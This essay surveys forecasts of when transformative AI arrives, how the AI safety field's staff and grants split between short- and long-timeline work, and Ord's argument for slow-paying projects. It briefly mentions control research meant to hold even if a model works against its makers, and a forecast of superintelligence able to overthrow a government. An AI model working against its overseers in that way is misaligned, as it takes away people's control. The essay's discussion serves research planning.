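Even in November, the field had not agreed on 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline when it was only a possibility. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were making updates they should have made months earlier, since the companies had been describing their own acceleration all along.

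These swings are evidence for broad distributions. Lifland's median moved four years later between April and November 2025. A year after that, every author's forecast in the update put the chance of white-collar automation by the end of 2027 at 35% or higher. A forecaster whose dates can move that far on one year's evidence has good reason to allow for the next year's evidence to reverse the change.

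### Erdil's case for later dates

Ord chose Erdil as the long-timelines forecaster to contrast with Amodei. He describes Erdil as a co-founder of Epoch AI and gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and he explained his current view in a late November conversation with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median for full automation is now 2040.

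Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supplies of computer chips and data from the outside world are roughly fixed, but AI systems find ways to do more with the same chips, and the improved systems then find further improvements. If this loop continues for many rounds, it could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

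The loop could stall, because each round has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems have grown harder. AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend much of their time waiting for results. Kokotajlo expects many of the limits of present systems, such as their need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear once research speeds up.

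This disagreement determines how much the different thresholds matter. If Kokotajlo is right, full automation of AI R&D and transformative AI will probably arrive close together, so a forecast of one is nearly a forecast of the other. If Erdil is right, AI could take over AI research in 2028 and full automation could still come a decade or more later, which would leave time for many slow projects.

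Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes a more sceptical position without naming a date in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, we could not use even the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to predict when mass unemployment, one of Ord's examples, would come.

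Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil put the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both said that civilisation needed a plan in either case.

### How much probability is left for later arrival

The forecasts below use different thresholds, so they are not directly comparable. The right-hand column shows each forecast's probability of arrival after the stated date.

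| Forecaster, date in 2026 | Threshold | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Summit respondents (median), February | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 jobs, physical work included | 50% after 2033 |
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | About 80% after early 2031; 50% after 2038 |
| Greenblatt, March | Full automation of AI R&D | About 75% after late 2028; 50% after early 2031 |
| LEAP panel (median), April–May | AI surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | 50% after 2050 |
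| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% after 2027 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 67% after November 2027 |
| Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | 35% after 2027 |
| Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 80% after 2028 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | 50% after 2040 |

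"Later" in several of these rows means 2028 or 2029, which is still a short timeline. Counting from December 2026, a longer-timeline world is one in which transformative AI arrives after 2031. Most of the November forecasts are not that precise. Lifland and colleagues leave 35–65% for the period after 2027, but that includes 2028 to 2031, so their probability for a longer-timeline world must be lower, perhaps much lower. Ord's and Erdil's figures and the LEAP panel's median imply that such worlds are more likely than not.

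Any single probability therefore depends on how far one trusts the November evidence. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's reasoning could reasonably put the chance of a short-timeline world at 0.7 or more, which is above the highest value in the worked example. Someone who gives equal weight to Kokotajlo and Erdil would put it near one half. A figure as low as Ord's 20% for five years was easier to defend in March than it is now, though his threshold is more demanding than most of the others.

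The November forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, and Christiano assumes the same in his one-in-three estimate. But both call for a pause or a slowdown, and Mowshowitz notes that timelines become longer if companies or governments agree to one. Suppose the chance of white-collar automation before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall probability is then 40%. People who plan around the 50% figure ignore the chance that their own side's campaign for more time succeeds.

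## Where the field's people and money go

Nobody has published a count of how much of the field's effort targets each AI arrival date. People have suggested making one, but so far there are only staff lists, publication lists and grant records sorted by topic. In his Forethought essay, Ord's evidence that the field is betting on early arrival is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. This is weak evidence of what people work on, because someone may plead for short-timeline work precisely when hardly anyone is doing it.

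### Staff and publications

The fullest staff list is the one behind *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Its author found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what the author calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff. Each organisation has a single label. Adding up the active organisations under each label gives these rounded totals:

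| Label | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical: miscellaneous | 210 |
| Technical: interpretability (how models work inside) | 120 |
| Technical: evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Technical: safety of language models | 80 |
| Technical: reinforcement learning | 30 |
| Technical: security | 20 |
| Technical: mathematical and conceptual theory | 10 |
| Technical: other | 50 |
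| Non-technical: governance | 220 |
| Non-technical: research | 160 |
| Non-technical: advocacy | 80 |
| Non-technical: other | 30 |

The labels are crude. All 40 of Anthropic's people are listed under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams for evaluations, the character of its models, and control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its makers. One training organisation appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told the author that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 people work on anything relevant.

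But most readers thought the total was too low. One pointed out that the author's figures for past years rise with every revision, because the author keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that continues, the true total for 2025 would be 50–100% higher. Another objected that the list only counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work but don't call it AI safety. The author accepted this. A corrected version, also called *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, has 604 active technical staff instead of 620.

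Even a corrected list would not show which timelines people's work is meant for. One interpretability researcher may be building a monitor for a company's next model, while another is seeking a complete account of how neural networks compute. But the list does make it look unlikely that the field is betting everything on 2027. About 130 of the 620 technical staff are in university groups, where much of the work is training doctoral students. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the most famous short-timeline scenario, has five people.

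Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers a year of alignment papers and forum posts, and sorts about 800 of them by research agenda. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. In the full listing, about 200 outputs fall under interpretability and its neighbours, 180 under evaluations and 65 under theory. The largest single agenda is red-teaming (attacking current models to see what they do), with 57 outputs. Sparse coding (trying to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts) is second, with 44.

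Red-teaming tests current models, so its results date quickly, although the methods may last. Sparse coding is harder to classify. It was originally meant to explain models thoroughly, but the review also has a "pragmatic interpretability" entry for people who use simple tools on urgent problems and give up on complete explanations. That entry has only three outputs, which might suggest that most interpretability researchers were still doing the slower work of seeking complete explanations in 2025. But the number of papers is a poor measure of effort, because a red-teaming paper may take a few weeks and a theoretical result several years. The review also leaves out policy and covers only public work. One reader found that three titles in a small section were made up, apparently by a language model, although the links led to real pages.

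The review's figures for the AI companies affect the total more. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the company with the highest share and less than 1% at the company with the lowest. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on what it calls iterative alignment, which mostly means adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training. That is nearly as many as all the technical staff on the staff list, which includes only 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Whether those 500 belong to the field depends on how the field is defined. Many of them would do much the same work at a company with no interest in catastrophic risk, because customers want models that follow instructions.

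Trainees are another large group missing from the list. AI safety research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, by a rough estimate, which is about twice the field's listed staff in 2025. Most fellowships last a few months, and many fellows finish a paper in that time. This is fast work if the goal is the paper, but if the goal is to add a researcher to the field, the benefit may come only in the 2030s.

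### Grants

Money has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and plans to commit over $1 billion in 2026. (Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and giving them organisations to work in.) In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

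Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures, many of them best guesses, for 13 funders. The figures total roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so whether the field's money is overconcentrated depends heavily on its choices.

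Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Her staff profile adds that the team sets up new projects itself as well as looking for them, and that she ran the capacity-building programme until 2024. According to a post by Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, the other AI teams divide their work by theme and "hedge across different possible timelines". The head has shortened their own timelines but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

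This is the closest thing to direct evidence about the portfolio, and it seems to describe a hedge. But it is a funder's description of itself, and it doesn't include a budget for Zabel's team. A team that hedges by theme could still put four-fifths of its money into projects that lose their value after 2031.

Some of the largest recent grants are public:

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
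| Resolution | $160 million | Rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Technical research, including control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| Kairos | $50 million for two years | University groups, training, new organisations |
| Institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Drawing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

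This work is hard to sort by timeline, because a quick decision or a short grant doesn't mean the work will produce results soon. Redwood's work on control is for the first dangerous systems, so it looks like short-timeline work. Kairos began by supporting university student groups, whose members will mostly be junior researchers in 2030, yet the size and speed of its grant suggest haste. Kairos has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, but a new institute for mathematicians will take years to produce results.

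Records from earlier years point more clearly towards fast work, though they cover less money. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), an automated fact-checking page, quotes a LessWrong analysis in which 68% of the roughly $28 million in technical safety grants recorded for Open Philanthropy in 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's own figure for that year is $168 million, which includes security and fieldbuilding, so evaluations could have been a far smaller share of its whole portfolio.

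The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller but easier to examine. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025 to assign each one or two causes, and found that AI received 86% of the $34 million. This method does not distinguish work that assumes advanced AI will arrive early from work that assumes it will arrive late. Tallinn's priorities include off-switches and limits on AI, which people could want this year, as well as technology to improve human intelligence. In 2026 the fund added a separate round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, which suggests that it is not betting everything on advanced AI arriving in 2027.

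Money may also be the wrong measure of the field's priorities. In May 2026 *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and that a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year. A commenter doubted that staff were so scarce and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that such groups may already be waiting for a renewal, may want money from another funder, or may be able to spend more only on work below the funder's bar. If grantmakers' time is the limit, the best sign of priorities is what grantmakers work on. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, but neither organisation says how many are on Zabel's team, a number that would be a better guide than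 any of the grant totals.

### What the institutional moves show

Several organisations have changed course since 2024. People gave a mix of reasons for these changes, although at first glance most of the changes look like a rush to prepare for advanced AI arriving soon.

80,000 Hours is the clearest case of an organization using an expected arrival date for AGI to choose its priority. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and its leaders cited the chance that AGI would come by 2030. But career advice mostly takes effect slowly, since someone who changes career because of a podcast may need several years to become useful.

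The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 is much weaker evidence of a turn to short timelines, even though its successor is called the Transformative AI Fund. The fund had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and projects too small for larger funders. *Closing the LTFF* gives other reasons for the closure. The managers had better uses for their time, and other grantmakers had moved into the area. The grants the author liked most, to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, also tended to create legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. Before the name changed, most of the fund's recent grants were already about AI, and its grantmaking had fallen from $5–6 million a year to about $1.2 million in 2025.

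EA Funds, which runs the new fund, stresses urgency in its launch post, citing an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. But the urgency comes from an expected wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations take time to found, and the fund wants them to exist when the money arrives. It will support technical safety, governance (including governance after AGI) and fieldbuilding, mostly with grants below $150,000. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. That leaves small donors with fewer general funds for catastrophic risks. None of this amounts to a choice between preparing for AGI in 2028 and preparing for it in 2040.

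The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship is a more suggestive case. Manifund reports that the institute has paused it and won't take applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. A funder might do this because it expects transformative AI by 2030, or because it is unhappy with its selection process.

Shorter timelines did change behaviour at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. According to the recruiting post, as the staff's timelines shortened, they moved from answering applications towards finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations. They closed one of their open calls to make time for this. Ord lists founding an organisation as work that produces results only after a number of years, so the funder responded to shorter timelines by doing more of a kind of work that he associates with longer ones.

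Trends can reverse quickly, as happened in foundational theory. In 2024, the staff list dropped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ten theorists and added five people from the institute under advocacy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also closed that year. This left eight people under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. An observer at the end of 2025 could have concluded that the field had given up on slow theory.

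In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, to a theory group called Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The whole grant is nearly as large as everything the funder committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The AI Security Institute has also put money into alignment research through a programme with outside partners, and has announced the first 60 grants and total support of £27 million.

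But Resolution's founders want to work faster than theorists used to, by having AI systems do much of the research. If they are right, a subject that used to need decades could be attempted before superintelligence arrives, though Resolution treats it as an open question whether automated research can make theory progress fast enough. Counting all theory under "later arrival" would therefore misclassify $160 million, or at least classify it in a way its recipients would dispute.

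### The charge that the field is too slow

Some people think the field focuses too little on short timelines. Michael Dickens spent three months reviewing the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which wrote the report's executive summary. According to the summary, much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. Rethink Priorities therefore considers non-technical work suited to short timelines undervalued. Its examples are work to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue, demonstrations of dangerous abilities for decision-makers, and peaceful public campaigns timed to particular policy decisions.

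Dickens argues that research reduces risk only if a government or a company acts on it, so somebody has to write the law and persuade people to pass it. The summary cites quick estimates that funding for such work is less than a tenth of funding for research. Dickens thinks there is probably not enough time for the ideal approach to AI policy, which would be to spend 10 to 20 years building up a research field, wait for a consensus to form, and only then campaign for what the experts agree on. He adds that even people who think timelines are probably long should agree that the field invests too little in work that would be useful if they are short.

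He prefers policy to technical work partly because he finds it easier to imagine policy work succeeding. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it, whereas he thinks alignment research is nowhere near a solution. He had earlier reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. He infers that tamer forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, even when clumsy, but admits that he has no direct evidence for this.

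The report covers 34 areas and 77 organisations but does not sort them by the AI timeline each one suits. The figure of 15 years is a judgement. Dickens concentrated on advocacy and on the effects of AI on animals, left technical research aside, and did not seriously try to measure how work is divided between research and advocacy. He has no background in policy, and he thinks a moratorium on the most advanced AI would be the best outcome, so advocacy looks better to him than it would to someone who wants companies to continue with better safeguards.

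Some independent evidence supports the narrower claim that researchers outnumber advocates. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. In the staff list the ratio is two to one, with 160 people under research and 80 under advocacy. But the list also has 220 people under governance, including 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute, who can put research into practice without campaigning. If they count as implementation, the gap is much smaller than Dickens's figure of one tenth implies. Many of the leaders surveyed in February 2026 still wanted more advocacy, as Dickens does.

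Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, made a related complaint in *What's the short timeline plan?*, a January 2025 post. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and worried that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. The plan he sketched put monitoring, control, evaluations and security first, and left much of interpretability and longer-range alignment research for a second layer. He wanted decisions about what existing staff would do, and in what order, more than he wanted additional staff.

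His complaint is compatible with Ord's, because a field can talk constantly about 2027 and use it to recruit people, yet still have no plan for it. Zabel's team began work later that year, so at least one major funder had come to see the same gap. If Dickens and Hobbhahn are right, the people Ord hears pleading for short-timeline work are asking for something the field had been neglecting.

### Five activities, three ways to sort them

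Ord and Dickens see opposite faults in the same field partly because they sort work by different rules. Ord's remark about pleas concerns the date people say they are preparing for, while Dickens looks at how long work takes to produce results. Ord's advice for longer timelines is to be less excited about work that depends on the details of today's world. This suggests a third rule, under which a project belongs to short-timeline worlds if it would lose most of its value once other companies or another kind of AI had taken the lead.

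| Activity | Date its people state | Payoff lag | Dependence on today's companies and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Usually none | Long for full explanations, short for monitoring tools | High |
| Evaluations | Usually none | Short | High |
| Policy research | Usually none | Long | Lower |
| Training fellowships | Usually none, though funders cite urgency | Long | Low |
| Safety work inside companies | Early, if staff share their leaders' dates | Short | Very high |

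Safety work inside AI companies counts as short-timeline work under every classification rule. Arb Research lists company leaders' predicted dates for fully automating AI research. The earliest is mid-2027, and the latest is a range from 2028 to 2035. Safety staff may disagree with these dates, but they work to their company's release schedule.

Whether interpretability counts as work for short or long timelines depends on how it is classified. Judged by how long it takes to pay off, most of the ambitious work is for longer timelines, since a complete account of a model's workings could take decades. But it studies today's neural networks. One small research agenda in the review starts from the worry that current methods for reading and steering a model's internal states won't transfer if later AI runs on something different, such as hardware modelled on the brain. Ambitious interpretability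 research could therefore come too late to help by 2028 and still be out of date by 2045.

Fellowships belong with later arrival if grants are sorted by lag and dependence, because a trained researcher can move to whichever company or problem matters in 2035. But many fellowships would fall under early arrival if grants were sorted by the funder's stated motive, because Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one of its reasons for spending more on the field, and that spending includes fieldbuilding.

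Whether evaluations count as short-timeline work depends on whether they must be adopted to have an effect. A test result is ready in weeks, but if the main effect is a law that makes such tests compulsory, the lag is years. Evaluations then belong with work suited to longer timelines, where Dickens puts policy research. Some policy research can also be classed as short-timeline work. A study of how to enforce a pause would be useful within months if a government wanted one, and a proposal to make companies' published safety policies legally binding depends heavily on today's companies.

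The staff list shows roughly how much these choices matter. It includes about 110 people at AI companies, 80 in interpretability elsewhere, 100 in evaluations, 160 in policy research and 30 running training programmes, or 480 in all. The middle column below sorts them by the categories in the table above, with interpretability under long payoff lag. The right-hand column adds the 500 company staff from Arb Research's estimate.

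| Rule | Short-timeline share | Share with 500 more company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date | 23% | 62% |
| Payoff lag | 44% | 72% |
| Dependence on today's companies and systems | 60% | 81% |

Depending on the counting rule, between 23% and 60% of the same 480 people count as working on short timelines, and adding the extra company staff can raise the share to 81%. In the worked example, the best share was 46% or 75%, depending on the forecast. The staff data can therefore support the charge that the field focuses too much on short timelines or the charge that it focuses too little, and much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted a single forecast. Under the first rule, which gives 23%, the other 77% can't be counted as working for later arrival either, because most of them have not named a date.

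### A count that could settle the matter

A useful count would start with projects instead of organisations, because Anthropic alone has people on half a dozen kinds of work. It would also need figures directly from funders, because Coefficient Giving's public database omits the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman, which total over $240 million. Researchers should include all of the few largest grants, because these affect the result so much, and take a random sample of the rest. Resolution's grant equals about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so misclassifying it could shift the result by about 16 percentage points.

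The main question to each project leader would be how much of the project's value would remain if a fixed threshold, say the full automation of AI R&D, were reached at the end of 2027, 2031, 2035 or 2045. These dates would replace the words "short" and "long". The answers would give a curve for each project instead of a single category. For example, a control project might keep 90% of its value for 2027 and 30% for 2045, while a university group might have the reverse.

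Leaders have an obvious motive to say that their work is valuable whatever happens, so two outsiders should rate each project without seeing the leader's answers, and the researchers should publish how often the raters disagreed. To help catch empty answers, the researchers should also ask leaders what they would stop doing tomorrow if they learned that AI would not arrive before 2040. A leader who would change nothing is not relying on an early date, even if they often mention 2027.

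Staff and money need separate totals, because a $70 million grant for computing may fund fewer jobs than a $10 million grant for training. Company staff also need a separate line, so that readers can decide whether to count the 500 people who adjust models' behaviour as part of the field.

Suppose both the leaders and the raters thought that over 80% of effort would lose most of its value if AI came after 2031. Ord's charge of overconcentration would be hard to reject for anyone who thought early arrival was less than 50% likely and that effort counted about twice as much if AI came early. If most projects instead lost their value when AI came early, Dickens would be right that the field is too slow. If most projects kept a good part of their value at every date, the charge of overconcentration would be much weaker. The curves would also provide the fraction of short-timeline work that carries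 over to longer-timeline worlds, which the worked example had to assume.

None of this would be very expensive. The survey of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants covered 89 organisations using their websites, and a few hundred short interviews would cover most of the field's money. Keeping the result current would be harder, because Coefficient Giving's commitments will roughly triple between 2025 and 2026. Even a careful count of last year's grants would already miss most of the money.

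## The case that slow-paying work is undersupplied

Without a count of the field's projects, Ord can't show directly that too few of them suit later arrival. His practical argument starts with one person choosing what to work on, and it has five steps:

- Some projects need five years or more before they have much effect.
- Their effects can compound, so a slow project may end up doing many times as much good as a quick one.
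- The chance that transformative AI arrives first lowers a slow project's expected value only in proportion.
- For many people, a slow project is therefore still the best option.
- The field underrates such projects and has too few of them.

The Forethought essay lists nine kinds of slow work, including doing foundational research, making a major career change, and climbing the ranks of a government or large organisation. Ord accepts that quicker work would be better than most of these if the next three years were all that mattered.

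His main example of compounding is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. As a graduate student, he worked out how much good he could do by donating over his career, and in 2009 he and MacAskill founded the organisation so that others would do the same. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that the result is thousands of times what he would have achieved alone. He also cites the growth of AI governance since Dafoe proposed the field.

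Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done, since many people working on the biggest risks tell him it inspired them. After it came out, he believed there was no time to write another, which he now thinks was probably a mistake.

In the full transcript of his interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord explains that he was reacting to some people who expect AI soon and had declared that everybody should do only work that could show results within about 12 months. Wiblin had never heard anyone go that far. Ord acknowledged that these people may only have wanted to nudge a field that was too slow, and that few would follow their advice anyway.

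### When a slow project still wins

On Ord's forecast, a book that takes five years to write has a one-in-five chance of coming too late. If it would do no good late, that risk lowers its expected value by 20%. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative, in which case it would still be far better after a reduction of 20% or even 50%.

He thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if transformative AI arrived before the work could help. An author whose manuscript was at the publisher by then would bitterly regret the last three and a half years, but the decision to write it could still have been right, given what the author knew at the start. The field as a whole does have good reason to worry about early arrival, because it would ruin all the slow projects at once, and a field that had nothing else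 would be helpless in 2028.

Ord counts another disadvantage of slow work. AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work is worth more if it is done now. He says that in some cases this matters more than the chance that slow work will pay off too late.

Let q be the chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off, and let m be the multiplier for work done while the field is small. The slow project's value is multiplied by 1 − q, and the quick one's by m. Despite both disadvantages, the slow project is worth more if its unadjusted value is more than m / (1 − q) times the quick one's.

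| Chance that AI arrives first (q) | Advantage needed if m = 1 | If m = 1.5 | If m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

For a five-year project, the top row matches Ord's forecast and the second row matches Kokotajlo's from early 2026. A value of 0.65 suits someone who leans towards the forecasts of November 2026. With m at 1.5, a project with a tenfold advantage remains the better choice until q reaches 85%, but one with a twofold advantage remains so only until q reaches 25%.

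The value of 1.5 for m is only an illustration, and m could be much higher. Five more years of growth at about 40% a year would make the field 5.4 times as large. If the value of an extra person fell in proportion, the book would need an advantage of 6.7 even on Ord's forecast. But m could also be close to 1 for someone who takes up a subject that nobody else is likely to enter, because the subject would still be uncrowded in five years.

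The right q depends on which event would make the project useless. A new alignment method has to be ready before AI can take over. An institute that plans for a world with little work left has to be ready before large numbers of people start losing their jobs, which may be much later. Ord suspects that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. He guesses that acquiring them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. So a person with a single forecast of AI progress might use a q of 0.65 for the alignment method and a much lower one for the institute.

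Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He offers no data for this, only the observation that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. On his forecast, with m at 1.5, the guess implies that about half of such five-year projects have an advantage of more than 1.9.

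It is harder to say how many slow projects would still be the better choice at a higher q, because that depends on how much their advantages vary. If the advantages follow a power law, with most modest and a few very large, and half exceed 1.9, then about a fifth exceed 4.3. Someone who accepts Ord's guess about projects but prefers the November forecasts might then still choose the slow option one time in five.

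A slow career that might not succeed has to be worth more, if it does succeed, than a slow project with a certain result. Ord describes someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035, and thinks this is a very reasonable plan. His own forecast gives roughly a 60% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, so the person has about a 30% chance of reaching the post in time. With m at 1.5, the post has to be worth five times as much as the best quick option. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, it has to be worth about ten times as much. Some posts may well meet that requirement, particularly for someone who has already spent a few years working toward one and has better odds than a newcomer.

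Greenblatt's reply to the essay led Ord to concede to 80,000 Hours that he had "maybe focused too much on this haircut possibility", meaning the loss from being late. Greenblatt argues that effort also counts for more in short-timeline worlds for reasons other than neglect. If he is right, every number in the table rises. Ord answered that those reasons matter more for a safety theorist, who could spend a decade on something unproductive, than for a civil servant.

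A high threshold for one person doesn't mean that the field should abandon slow work. In a 2026 forum comment, Ord applied a similar discount for the chance that AI systems will later do so much research on a topic that human work on it now is unnecessary. A 50% chance of this roughly halves the value of working on the topic, and a 90% chance cuts it to a tenth. He calls the discount a factor rather than a filter that removes the topic altogether. If returns are logarithmic, the field should do half as much work on a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant as on an equally important topic with no such chance, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%.

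The same reasoning applies to lateness. At q = 0.65, slow work should get about 35% as much effort as equally valuable quick work. This is a large cut, but a field that followed the 12-month rule would put no effort into slow work.

### Examples that all succeeded

Giving What We Can, *The Precipice* and AI governance all did well, so they can't show how often slow projects fail. Most new organisations never attract 10,000 people. Looking only at successes is even more misleading for work that compounds, because a few huge successes account for most of the average impact.

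Suppose one new organisation in 20 does 40 times as much good as the best quick option and the other 19 do no good. The average advantage is then 2, which is just above the 1.9 needed on Ord's forecast but well below the 4.3 needed at q = 0.65. Someone who had heard only of the successful organisation would estimate the advantage at 40 and choose the slow project in either case.

Ord's account may also give the founders too much credit. Governments started asking for advice on AI largely because AI became powerful, and they would probably have wanted that advice even if Dafoe had never begun his work. In that case, his early start gave the field some extra years of preparation, which are valuable but worth much less than the field itself.

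Much of the benefit of compounding comes late, a drawback that the book example leaves out. Ord recalls that, five years after he first had the idea for Giving What We Can, dozens of people were working together on it and related projects. Reaching the 10,000 took about 17 years. A project might do one unit of good in its fifth year and three more in its twelfth. On Ord's forecast, the early unit keeps 80% of its value but the later three keep only about 50%, so the project keeps 2.3 units out of 4, or 57%. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, it keeps about 30%. People will overrate a movement if they judge it by its size after 17 years but discount it as though everything arrived in year five.

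None of this refutes the argument, because quick projects fail too, and many safety papers change nothing. A fair comparison would set the average slow project against the average quick one, and the threshold applies to honest estimates of those averages. The examples do show that very large multipliers are possible within a working life, and some of Giving What We Can's growth came within five years.

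When people compare several options, the one that looks best is often one they have overestimated. Estimates are likely to be less accurate for a ten-year plan than for a six-month one, so a slow project whose estimated value barely clears the threshold probably falls short of it.

### Benson-Tilsen's earlier version

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a similar complaint in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), almost three years before Ord's. He roughly estimated a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and a median arrival date of about 2075, which looks far too late compared with forecasts made in 2026. But part of his argument applies even if those estimates are wrong.

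He asks us to suppose that a consensus on early arrival is completely correct. Each funder uses it to rank projects and pays for the few at the top, without checking what the others fund. These projects all help if AGI comes within 10 years. A project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets no money, even if the consensus leaves a substantial chance of AGI taking that long. This is the failure from the worked example, in which a thousand people separately make the same choice.

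Benson-Tilsen argues that the gap also persists because people don't propose slow projects, expecting that they won't get funding. Funders, in turn, don't fund such projects because they see no good proposals, and this doesn't bother them much because they expect AGI soon. If he is right, counting grants and rejected applications would miss the problem, because it would leave out projects that nobody proposed.

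Alongside familiar work, such as alignment research and a moratorium on research into more capable AI, he named two projects that could take decades:

- **Human intelligence enhancement.** If alignment is too hard for people as they are but not for people with enhanced intelligence, then producing those people a year sooner would be worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year.
- **"Confrontation-worthy empathy".** This means understanding another person so thoroughly that one could tell an AI developer that success would kill everyone, and the developer would be able to take it in. He thought that therapists and similar groups had some of the skill but weren't pushing themselves hard enough.

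A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy replied that many more interventions might work over decades.

Benson-Tilsen also had a bleaker motive than Ord. He believed that if AGI came within five years everyone would die, because nobody would have solved alignment well enough by then. He thought that people who could do nothing about early arrival should stop worrying about it and work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years, though he did not conclude that everyone should switch to slow work. People who are more hopeful about early arrival have less reason to follow that advice.

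Benson-Tilsen argued again in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) that people trying to reduce existential risk "fairly strongly" overemphasise plans that help if AGI comes in under 10 years. Abram Demski, who also works on alignment and was his partner in the dialogue, leaned towards early dates but admitted that his forecast depended heavily on who he had last talked to. His median was decades away after a conversation with Benson-Tilsen, and a single-digit number of years away after one with Kokotajlo.

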